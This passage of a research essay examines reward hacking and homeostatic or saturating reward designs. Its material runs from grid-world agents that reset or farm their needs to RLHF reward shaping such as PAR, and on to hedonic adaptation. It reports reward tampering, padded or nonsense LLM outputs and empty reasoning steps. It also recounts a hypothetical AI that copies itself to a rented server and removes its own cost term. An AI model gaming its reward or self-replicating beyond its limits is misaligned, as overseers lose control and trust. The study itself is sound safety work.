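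The trained agents chose actions almost at random and were hardly addicted to the reset. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and with seven actions its maximum is about 1.95. In DoorKey, the median entropy at the end of training was 1.84 to 1.94 with the reset action and 0.07 to 1.14 without it. The agents used the reset on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 percent when they grew quickly, whereas random choice would give 14 percent. They picked up the key in at least 73 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75 reward available.

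Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would reset its needs about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it would collect almost all the need reward the cap allows without learning anything. The need reward can therefore teach it little besides when to press. Reaching the goal earns a larger reward, but a random agent seldom reaches it, and normalization scales the reward for that rare success relative to the frequent small rewards.

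The training logs fit this account. Half of the DoorKey agents with the reset action first reached the goal within about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps, and only one never reached it. Of the 77 that reached it but failed in the end, only seven had partly learned the task and then declined. The others reached the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it. A learner that explored better, or was less prone to keep acting at random, might have succeeded with the same reward.

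#### Charging for the reset

A fee for each reset brought the task back. Metoyer tested this in DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalization on.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, an agent that pressed at random would lose about 9 points in a full episode, far more than the 0.75 it could gain from its needs, so it no longer benefited from staying random. Learning was still slower than without the reset action, and the success rate averaged 60 percent over all of training instead of 90 percent.

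The penalty works because the experimenter knows exactly which action is tampering and can apply the penalty every time. Outside a toy environment, recognising tampering is the difficult part. A system that could recognise every act of tampering could penalise all of them, whether or not the agent had artificial needs.

#### What the needs contributed

The needs helped as long as the agent could not reset them. With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with slowly growing needs solved it in all 20. Agents with the same needs and an action that reset them solved it in only 1 of 20.

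However, the benefit came from a one-time reward for picking up the key and opening the door, not from hunger building up again. A designer could provide that reward without modeling needs. Metoyer also trained agents whose needs never grew back, and they first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs did. On its own, the need for new views guided exploration less well than an ordinary novelty bonus. In the easiest comparison, it led to 11 solved runs out of 20, against 17 for the bonus.

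### Farming under a cap

Some agents farmed their needs even without the reset action. In DoorKey with normalization on, they repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, and more agents did this when the needs grew faster. None of 20 agents did it at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

Farming was a losing strategy. Metoyer examined nine agents that farmed at the fastest rate, 1/20 per step, and found that their needs lost them between 1.3 and 1.5 points per episode. Picking up the key relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum.

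At a growth rate of 1/40, agents farmed in none of 60 runs with normalization off, compared with 27 of 60 with it on. A later planned test found the same pattern, with farming in 0 of 20 runs with normalization off and 9 of 20 with it on. But turning normalization off is not a general remedy, because agents with only the task reward then never learned DoorKey, and agents with the reset action still failed.

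When Metoyer instead gave a fixed bonus for every relevant event, with no cap, all 20 agents farmed it with normalization off, picking up objects about 297 times per episode and collecting 77 points. The cap does seem to have made a difference in this setting, since the agents did not farm the limited reward. In KeyCorridor, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training but faded, and none of the 80 runs ended in farming.

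#### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One of the failures was a formula for how tempting a cycle of dropping and picking up should be, given the growth rate, the discount and the size of the need reward. According to the formula, stronger discounting should have cut the number of agents farming from 7 in 10 to at most 2, but 7 still farmed.

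Starting some agents in the goal's room early in training made no difference, with 10 of 20 still farming compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. This counts against the idea that agents farmed because they discovered farming before they found the goal. Metoyer also expected agents to keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1, with only 3 of 20 solving the task, and expected 12 of 20 to farm in KeyCorridor when needs grew fastest. Calculating which behaviour earns the most reward was a poor way to predict what these agents would learn.

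Both tasks are small grid worlds, and almost every run used the same PPO settings. Metoyer did not vary the small bonus for random behaviour, which could matter a great deal when the failed policies are nearly random. The reset was always within reach. The comparison between successful and unsuccessful episodes assumes a full view of the grid, but the agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. A software fault hid door openings during the first episode in each training environment, with unknown effects on learning. These limitations do not affect the cap, which holds for any sequence of events, but the failure rates may be quite different for another learner.

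### Language models given set points

A language model can receive the same kind of goal in words. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) gave two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple 100-turn text games. After each turn, the model received the new levels and a separate reward for each objective, and it could still see the whole history. Each model played each game ten times.

In one game, two models each had to keep a single level near 100 while random changes pushed it up and down. Each unit a model consumed raised the level and earned a point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly managed this. In a second version with two independent levels, both models sometimes kept one level near its target and pushed the other far above it, often after dozens of sensible turns.

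In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini began adding larger and larger amounts to one of the levels, and on turn 99 of that game it added 325 units. That earned 325 points, but the level was by then almost 11,000 above its target, and the penalty was about 110,000 points. The points for consumption come on top of the penalties, so this reward has no telescoping cap. But staying near the target still scored far better, so there was no loophole to exploit and the behaviour was not reward hacking.

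Another game tested diminishing returns. The model could divide up to ten units per turn between two running totals, and each unit earned fewer points as its total grew. The model lost points if the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same total on every turn from the 11th to the 100th. On the last turn, those units earned about 0.9 points, and the penalty for the imbalance was 460 points. The units would have earned about 6.3 points in the other total. A hint to balance the totals improved results but did not prevent every failure.

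Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers instead of returning to the instructions. They may also generally tend to maximize, perhaps because their training simply added different goals together, which often makes it acceptable to pursue one and neglect another. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out failures by hand and give no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

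The games also do not show whether training on homeostatic rewards reduces hacking, because the rewards were text in the prompt and did not change the models' weights. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta propose training models with rewards that flatten or peak, so that balancing several goals becomes the best strategy, but they did not try it. Pihlakas had also designed eight grid-world benchmarks for agents that have to balance several needs, respect safety constraints and share resources. These benchmarks test for the same mistakes, such as maximizing something that should stay within a healthy range.

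### The debate over homeostatic objectives

Animals can have too much as well as too little of most things they need, and the case for such objectives starts from this fact. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that an agent has less reason to pursue a goal to extremes if the goal has a set point. An agent that needs 100 paperclips gains nothing from a million, and if it has other needs, neglecting them brings a large penalty. Squaring the distance from each target strengthens this effect. Missing one target by two units gives a penalty of 4, while missing two targets by one unit each gives a total of only 2, so the agent does better to spread its effort. Once every need is met, the agent can rest. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to be easier to interrupt, because it has less to lose.

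Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that simple circuits in the hypothalamus control a far more complicated learning system without retraining it, since hunger changes what an animal pursues from hour to hour while its behaviour remains coherent. If engineers could copy this arrangement, they could adjust an agent's goals while it was running, for example to correct a badly specified reward or make the agent more cautious.

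Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that a reward that depends on an internal state is ordinary reinforcement learning with extra inputs. A player might, for example, choose among three slot machines that dispense food, friendship and rest at different rates. If the player's needs change without the player sensing it, the player will choose badly until they learn from experience. The same thing happens if the needs stay fixed and the machines' odds change without warning. A feeling of hunger could signal the first change and an indicator light the second, and a learning algorithm treats both as observations. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a 2017 survey, likewise recommends that designers include internal variables in the state from which the agent learns.

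Byrnes is right about the mathematics. This matters for hijacking because the agent can learn to change its hunger by any available means, including a reset button, if hunger is just one more variable in its world. The cap comes from rewarding decreases in a quantity that can't fall below zero, so a designer could get the same cap without hunger, for example by using the number of unfinished tasks on a to-do list.

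The equivalence does not explain how quickly animals adjust. The sodium-deprived rats approached the salty lever before they could learn anything in their new state. Millidge's proposal is to learn a separate value for each kind of reward. The value of a situation is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, so for a fixed way of behaving the values add up in the same way as the rewards. If

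R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, then V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.

An agent that has learned separate values for food (V₁) and salt (V₂) can raise the weight on salt and immediately see which actions now look best. The combined values are exact only while behaviour stays fixed, and the best behaviour usually changes when the weights do. Averaging whole policies can also fail, since a driver who averages a left turn and a right turn drives straight ahead. Byrnes instead explains the rats' behaviour by many small predictors in the brain that signal, for instance, whether a taste of salt is coming. Under either account, rapid adjustment makes an agent easier to redirect but does not stop it from tampering with the signal that directs it.

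Byrnes also doubts that the brain contains a set point for body fat. In the leptin loop, fat stores settle where opposing influences balance, without any part of the circuit subtracting a current level from a target. Keramati and Gutkin accept that a system can work like this but answer that its resting level can still serve as the set point in their equations. If so, the drive function describes the behaviour, and engineers should not expect to find a matching part of the brain to copy.

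Alexander Turner, who has studied when artificial agents tend to seek power, disputes the claim that modest goals remove the incentive to seek it. A satisficer, in the formal sense, accepts any outcome above some threshold. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a room with ten. For most ways of assigning values to the outcomes, more of the acceptable ones are in the room, so an agent that picks among acceptable outcomes will usually go there. Money, resources and continued operation resemble the room because they keep many outcomes possible. Turner adds that this argument probably does not apply to what people loosely call "satisficing" in real systems.

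A homeostatic agent tries to get as close as possible to its target, so it is not quite a satisficer. Byrnes describes an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for a tiny increase in certainty. But the AI could get that increase with almost no effort by copying its code to a rented server, deleting the part of the copy that makes effort unpleasant, and letting the copy build the fortress.

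Pihlakas answers that a properly designed agent would have many needs and would be responsible for what its copies do, so harm to the other needs would count against the plan. He considers homeostasis necessary for a safe design but does not claim it is sufficient. This answer works only if the list of needs covers whatever the fortress would damage, and writing such a list is the old problem of specifying a reward. A cap on the reward limits what the agent can gain, but even a very small gain is enough to motivate a harmful action that has almost no downside for the agent.

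Millidge's examples show how an agent can subvert the loop that regulates its needs. Some people with bulimia eat and then vomit, which partly satisfies their hunger while they absorb few calories. Millidge also suspects that many people would remove the mechanisms that make pleasure fade if they could, and would then in effect wirehead themselves. People can't easily edit their hypothalamus, but a program may be able to change its needs if they are stored as numbers in memory.

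## Rewards that level off in language-model training

A homeostatic agent gets less reward from each unit of food as its need shrinks. A language model in training normally has no needs, but developers can still make its reward level off by converting the reward model's score into the training reward with a function that flattens at high scores.

Developers make rewards level off because very high scores mean less than they seem to. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its judgments. They found that optimizing too hard against the second model can make answers worse by the gold standard. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a similar set-up and found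 that one source of the error is answers unlike the reward model's training data. Their reward model agreed with the gold standard in 75.9 percent of comparisons when the trained policy's answer resembled that data, but in only 58.1 percent when it didn't, which is not far above guessing.

### From ceilings to smooth curves

The simplest method is a hard ceiling c:

r_RL = min(r, c).

Every point up to c counts in full and no point above it counts at all. Clipping adds a floor. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested a version whose limits depend on the running mean μ and standard deviation s of the scores:

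r_RL = clip(r, μ − s, μ + s).

A fixed ceiling is hard to place. A reward model's score has no natural zero, so the model may rate every answer to one question above every answer to another. A score of 5 could be mediocre for the first question and out of reach for the second. Two smoother methods therefore compare each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, whose score is r_ref. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the log-sigmoid transform,

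r_RL = log σ(r − r_ref),

and Fu and colleagues proposed Preference as Reward (PAR), which leaves out the logarithm:

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref).

The quantity σ(r − r_ref) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. PAR takes its reference answers from the starting model. By default it uses ten per prompt and averages the results, though one answer works about as well. The log-sigmoid transform usually uses a higher reference score. For helpfulness, only about 15 percent of the starting model's answers score above it.

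The marginal reward is the slope of the curve, or roughly how much reward one more point of score adds. The table lists it at four distances from the reference and includes a ceiling three points above the reference for comparison.

| Reward | 4 points below | At the reference | 2 points above | 4 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard ceiling at +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
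| Log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| PAR | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The two smooth curves are almost identical at high scores but very different at low ones. The log-sigmoid gives nearly full credit for improving a terrible answer, while PAR gives almost none until the answer gets close to the reference. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. PAR does this only because training begins with the model that wrote the reference answers, so most early scores fall on the steep part of the curve.

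Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' version uses a logarithm because of their goal for training. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference, and they want training to multiply each answer's starting probability by its chance of being good. Training with a KL penalty of strength 1 ideally multiplies that probability by e^u, up to a common factor, where u is the reward. Setting u to the logarithm of the chance of being good, log σ(r − r_ref), therefore meets their goal.

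Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent. Their raw scores differ by about 2.3 points, and e^2.3 is about 10, so training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's frequency relative to the first by about ten. A reader would barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The log-sigmoid transform reduces the factor to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

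Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. At every strength of KL penalty they tried, models trained on the transformed reward beat the starting model more often than models trained on the raw score. The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts. Training on the raw helpfulness score often turned answers into lists, and training on the raw harmlessness score often led to answers that recommended a therapist or another professional. Subtracting the reference without making the reward level off made no difference, and making it level off around zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score.

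### The PAR comparison

Fu and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on good answers, then trained this starting model with PPO once for each reward. Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, after adjusting for answer length. A model that had learned nothing would score 50 percent.

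| Reward used in training | Formula | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | r | 0.10% | 2.2 |
| Mean and standard-deviation scaling | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipping | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | 0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.56% | 1.7 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 66.98% | 1.3 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.81% | 1.3 |

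Training on the unshaped score made the model write nonsense. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Among the methods that changed the reward model itself, averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.67 percent, but two others, one of which tried to separate quality from length, gave 0 percent.

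Saturation alone does not explain the ranking. Min-max scaling is a straight line between the lowest and highest scores so far, yet it came within four points of PAR, and Fu and colleagues give no margin of error for that gap. Both methods keep rewards between 0 and 1. With min-max scaling, each new record score also widens the range being scaled, so every point of score then counts for less. Clipping has limits too, but they follow the running mean and so rise with the model's scores, which is a likely reason that clipping failed.

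The advantage of a curve that flattens became clearer with more training. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward models declined, while PAR's stayed high. They also tried hard ceilings of 5 and below, and found that lower ceilings reduced the score but improved the win rate.

### A steadier value estimate

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the value network, which predicts the baseline in PPO. This network is trained to reduce its squared error, so a few very large rewards can make its predictions inaccurate. The inaccurate predictions distort the advantages, and the policy then makes large changes in the wrong direction. In their runs, the value network's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the unshaped score.

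The paper supports this with a theorem that if the reward at every token stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, this allows a variance of one million. PAR has a much tighter limit because it gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the answer, and the variance of such a reward can't exceed 0.25. Steadiness also can't be the full explanation, because scaling rewards by their mean and standard deviation keeps typical rewards small too, and the model trained that way lost nearly every comparison.

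Tests with other algorithms fit the account better. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Two of the researchers also judged 200 of the PAR comparisons by hand and preferred the trained model in 70 and 71.5 percent of them, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 percent. With PPO and the unshaped score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama-3.1-8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base never collapsed, and PAR hardly helped it. Advantage actor-critic, an older algorithm that also has a value network, showed a similar contrast on Gemma2-2B, with a final win rate of 0.40 for the unshaped score and about 0.74 for PAR.

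GRPO has no value network for PAR to stabilize, and PAR helped less there. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 when it was trained on the unshaped score. With PAR, the score and the win rate still diverged, but the win rate ended higher, near 0.62. Qwen's win rate ended slightly higher without PAR (0.84) than with it (0.81).

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also undoes some of the flattening. Suppose three answers to a prompt score 0, 4 and 6 points above the reference. With raw scores, the advantages of the two better answers are 0.27 and 1.07. PAR turns the three scores into 0.500, 0.982 and 0.998, and the two advantages become 0.67 and 0.74, so training favours the 6 only slightly over the 4.

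Later in training the answers might score 4, 5 and 6. PAR's rewards are then 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which are almost equal, so their standard deviation is only 0.0065. After the division, the best answer has an advantage of 1.00 and the worst −1.36, compared with 1.22 and −1.22 for raw scores. The flattening works while the group still contains a poor answer, but it largely disappears once all the answers score highly, when it matters most.

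*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame the same step for reward hacking in image generators. Their reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, the division magnified the small differences, and the images grew unnaturally dark or oversaturated as the scores rose. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant called Dr.GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example above, it would give the best answer an advantage of just 0.007 and so preserve the flattening.

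### What bending the curve can change

Because the sigmoid always rises, the answer with the highest raw score still has the highest reward after the log-sigmoid or PAR transform. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in GRPO, too, a higher score within a group always means a higher advantage, whatever the answer's real quality. In best-of-k sampling, a model writes k answers and returns the one with the highest score, so with a single reward model, neither transform can change which answer it returns. A hard ceiling at c removes the incentive to score higher than c, but a good answer and a hacked one get the same reward if both exceed it.

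Saturation makes a difference when a policy's options are gambles. The policy applies the same habits to thousands of prompts, and a habit may succeed on some and fail on others. For example, a plain style might always score 1 point above the reference, while a style full of impressive phrases scores 10 above it on half the prompts and 4 below it on the rest.

| Average reward | Plain style | Impressive phrases |
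|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 3 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.31 | −2.01 |
| PAR | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The impressive phrases earn a higher reward under the raw score, but the plain style earns more under both curves. This is because the curves are concave: their slope decreases as the score rises, so a large gain cannot make up for a large loss. Saturation therefore discourages hacks that sometimes backfire but does little against one that works every time. If the phrases scored 10 on every prompt, for example, they would win under all three rewards.

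PAR is concave only above the reference. Below it, the slope increases with the score, which encourages gambling. For example, a model might have to choose between scoring 2 points below the reference for certain and tossing a coin between matching the reference and falling 6 points short. The certain option has the better raw average, −2 against −3, and also scores higher under the log-sigmoid, but PAR gives it 0.12 and the gamble an average of 0.25. On prompts that a model handles badly, PAR may therefore make a risky trick more attractive than the raw reward would.

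PAR also levels off rather late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8, but less closely above that. An answer reaches 0.8 when it scores about 1.4 points above the reference, where the slope of PAR is still 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum. Moving the whole curve to the right worked less well, because learning started slowly and hacking still appeared later in training. How quickly the reward should rise and level off is still an open question.

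PAR mostly delays hacking. Fu and colleagues report that it does little to improve the best model reached during training and mainly keeps the model good for longer. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a reward score, did about as well as PAR or better in several of their tests.

### Adding several rewards

Developers often train on a sum of rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. With raw scores, a very high value on one can hide a failure on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example with two answers. People would prefer the first to a reference answer 90 percent of the time on each quality. They would prefer the second 45 percent of the time for helpfulness and 99 percent of the time for harmlessness. The raw scores, measured from the references, are

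2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 and −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39,

so the sum treats the answers as equal. Adding logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and the log-sigmoid transform therefore compares

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45.

If the two judgements are independent, these products are the probabilities that each answer is good in both respects, and the balanced answer is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both. A more extreme answer might score 10 points above the reference on one quality and 3 below on the other. Its raw scores add up to 7, compared with 4 for an answer that is 2 points above on both. After the log-sigmoid transform, the extreme answer has the lower total (−3.05 against −0.25). Squared distances from several set points favour balance in the same way.

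Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared the sum of transformed scores with the best-performing weighted average of raw scores. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k sampling, where transforming the scores before adding them can change which answer has the highest total. It also won more often in models that training had barely changed and that had little opportunity to hack the reward, so part of its advantage came from balancing the two qualities better.

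Levelling off each reward does not limit the total if the model can collect the reward many times. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics, rewarding each step of the solution as well as the right answer. One model learned to add empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and collected a total reward of 146.42 on one question. Such steps scored only around 0.1 or 0.2, but every score was positive, so each added step raised the total.

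Their first remedy changes the reward for a step that scores r to

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.5, a sound step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and an empty one that scores 0.2 costs 0.3. The total can never rise above zero, so extra steps can't help. Their second remedy rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, and most of the terms cancel, as they do in the homeostatic reward. Both remedies stabilized training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These runs used PPO. Under GRPO a limit on the total may not be enough, since *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that a reward with a bounded total can still dominate the advantage after normalization.

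### Stopping at a target

A developer can train the model to reach a certain score and stop there, instead of giving less reward for high scores. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues call the best stopping score the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). Answers tend to improve as the score rises to this point and get worse as it rises further.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the words matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used a separate average of measures of text quality and variety. To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time, recorded this average during training, fitted a surface to the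 results and took its highest point. The two reward targets at that point worked better than the different targets they found by looking at each reward alone.

During training, the model's main objective was to stay close to its starting behaviour while meeting the targets. Each reward had a weight (a Lagrange multiplier) that rose while the score was below its target and fell once the score passed it. The most successful version required each score to equal its target and allowed negative weights, so the model lost reward for overshooting. Requiring each score only to reach its target did nearly as well, although the intent score drifted past the proxy point. Two other versions did worse. One maximized both scores under a ceiling, and the other used fixed weights to penalize the squared distance from the targets, which is close to a homeostatic drive.

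The targets had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10 percent, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. When they raised them by 10 percent, the scores rose beyond the useful range and quality fell. They also searched for targets within a single training run, repeatedly trying a pair, measuring quality and moving towards the better pairs. This saved a lot of computing, but some searches stopped at a pair that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall. Every version of the method needs occasional measurements of true quality, which for a chatbot usually means paying people to rate answers.

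A target offers little protection if hacking begins below it. Suppose the target is 5, and the model can reach it either by giving better answers or by padding its current ones. Both routes satisfy the constraint, so training favours whichever changes the model less, and that may well be padding. Wahi points out that an exploit can lie close to the starting behaviour or be present from the start. Saturating rewards have the same weakness. Under PAR, the first two points above the reference earn 76 percent of all the reward available above it, whether they come from better answers or from an exploit.

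Dai and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they tested constrained training on a 7-billion-parameter model. The constrained score stayed near its target, but the gold-standard score kept changing, so a target on the constrained score alone may not show where hacking starts. Some later work drops the upper limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, uses minimum thresholds, which protect a neglected goal but don't stop a model from overshooting.

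Early stopping is simpler still: developers check the model's quality from time to time and end training when it starts to fall. However, regular human ratings are expensive, and if the reward has several parts, each may stop being useful at a different time. Fu and colleagues suggest watching the reward itself, because with PAR it levelled off while the win rate was still high. *InfoRM* (2024) computes another warning sign from the reward model's internal representation of the answers.

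A plateau in the PAR reward is weak evidence of quality by itself, since the sigmoid flattens for any high-scoring answer, including a hacked one. If the model learns to hack before it learns anything useful, there is no good point to stop training.

### How far this resembles satiety

A hungry mouse finds the tenth mouthful less rewarding than the first because it has already eaten nine. Under PAR, the tenth point of score within an answer adds less reward than the first, but nothing carries over to the next answer, so the thousandth padded answer gets as much reward as the first. Even if the boat race's designers had applied a sigmoid to the points for each target, the agent could have kept circling in the lagoon.

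Constrained training comes closer to biological satiety because its weights change with the model's recent results. A weight that becomes negative above the target resembles alliesthesia, which can make sweetness unpleasant after eating. But hunger returns as the body uses up energy, whereas constrained training has no internal state that is used up and refilled, so the weight recovers only if the score drops.

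Saturation also depends on a score that the model can't manipulate. PAR's reference answers come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy can't change them. But a model that controls its own score can give itself a high one, as Africa and Ting's self-grading models did.

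## Hedonic adaptation and reward normalization

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or displeasure, as when people respond less to a reward once they have come to expect it, which they often do. By contrast, under a saturating reward, a model's thousandth padded answer earns as much as its first. Reward normalization, which measures each reward against other recent rewards, resembles hedonic adaptation in that a score that once stood out becomes ordinary as the average rises. However, normalization usually leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does not remove the incentive to learn a reward hack.

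### What people adapt to

The classic evidence for hedonic adaptation comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The winners also reported less pleasure from everyday things such as breakfast or a chat with a friend. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, below the comparison group's rating but above the middle of the scale.

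The study became the standard illustration of the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people return to a fixed level of happiness whatever happens to them. It was weak evidence for such a strong claim, because Brickman's group had no ratings from before the win and 22 winners are too few to reveal a modest lasting effect. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the gain lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

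Surveying the same people every year can also show how satisfied they were before an event. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used twenty waves of a German survey. Its data were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but men showed little sign of adapting to unemployment. Satisfaction often began to change before the event, as it would if people respond to what they anticipate. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* describes similar work by psychologist Richard Lucas with German and British data. The boost from marriage faded within a couple of years, yet Lucas concludes that "adaptation is not inevitable".

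A bad event can hurt more when it is repeated. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that life satisfaction generally fell further with each new spell of unemployment, whereas people were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, a paper on income and well-being, adds that people differ in how fast they adapt and in the level they return to, and that this level can change. Hedonic adaptation therefore varies across people and events, and it cannot be expected to cancel every change.

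These surveys mostly measure life satisfaction, a person's judgement of their life as a whole, which is only loosely related to the reward signal that shapes behaviour. A lottery winner may rate their life highly because they can pay their bills, but enjoy breakfast no more than they did before winning.

### Habituation to a repeated reward

Animal experiments give more direct evidence about the reward signal. Rats will work to switch on a light, although it meets no obvious need. They respond less and less within a session, and satiety cannot be the reason because the light does not feed them. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) argues that all rewards, including food and water, lose some of their power through repetition. It builds on experiments by Frances McSweeney, who found that animals working for food slow down during a session in ways that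 fullness does not explain well.

Lloyd and colleagues derive ten testable predictions about rewards from the known features of habituation, which have been studied mostly in reflexes. An animal should slow down sooner when rewards come closer together, and recover after a break. Changing the reward should revive its efforts, as should an unrelated surprise. In support of the prediction about surprise, one experiment found that people ate more while watching television. In the group's own work, rats responded less for a light when they received it more often, the opposite of the usual finding with food.

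The most troubling prediction for habituation as a safeguard is that animals habituate fastest to weak stimuli and may not habituate at all to very intense ones. Lloyd and colleagues accordingly place rewards on a continuum, with a light at one end and food for a hungry animal at the other. If this is right, habituation restrains the pursuit of minor pleasures well but does little to restrain the pursuit of the most powerful rewards. The rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation until they collapsed fit this pattern, although nobody ran those experiments to test it.

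### Why an expected reward stops being news

Learning theory offers one explanation of why expectation matters. A learner keeps an estimate V̂(s) of the discounted future reward from each situation s. After every step, it compares that estimate with what happened:

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the reward prediction error. A positive error raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it.

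Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on every press, and the learner predicts only that reward. Its estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the reward after each press. The prediction errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2, however often the learner presses. If the lever stops giving rewards after many presses, the next error is close to −1.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found activity that resembled this quantity. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. (Some drugs raise dopamine directly, and may keep producing an error signal however well the user predicts them.)

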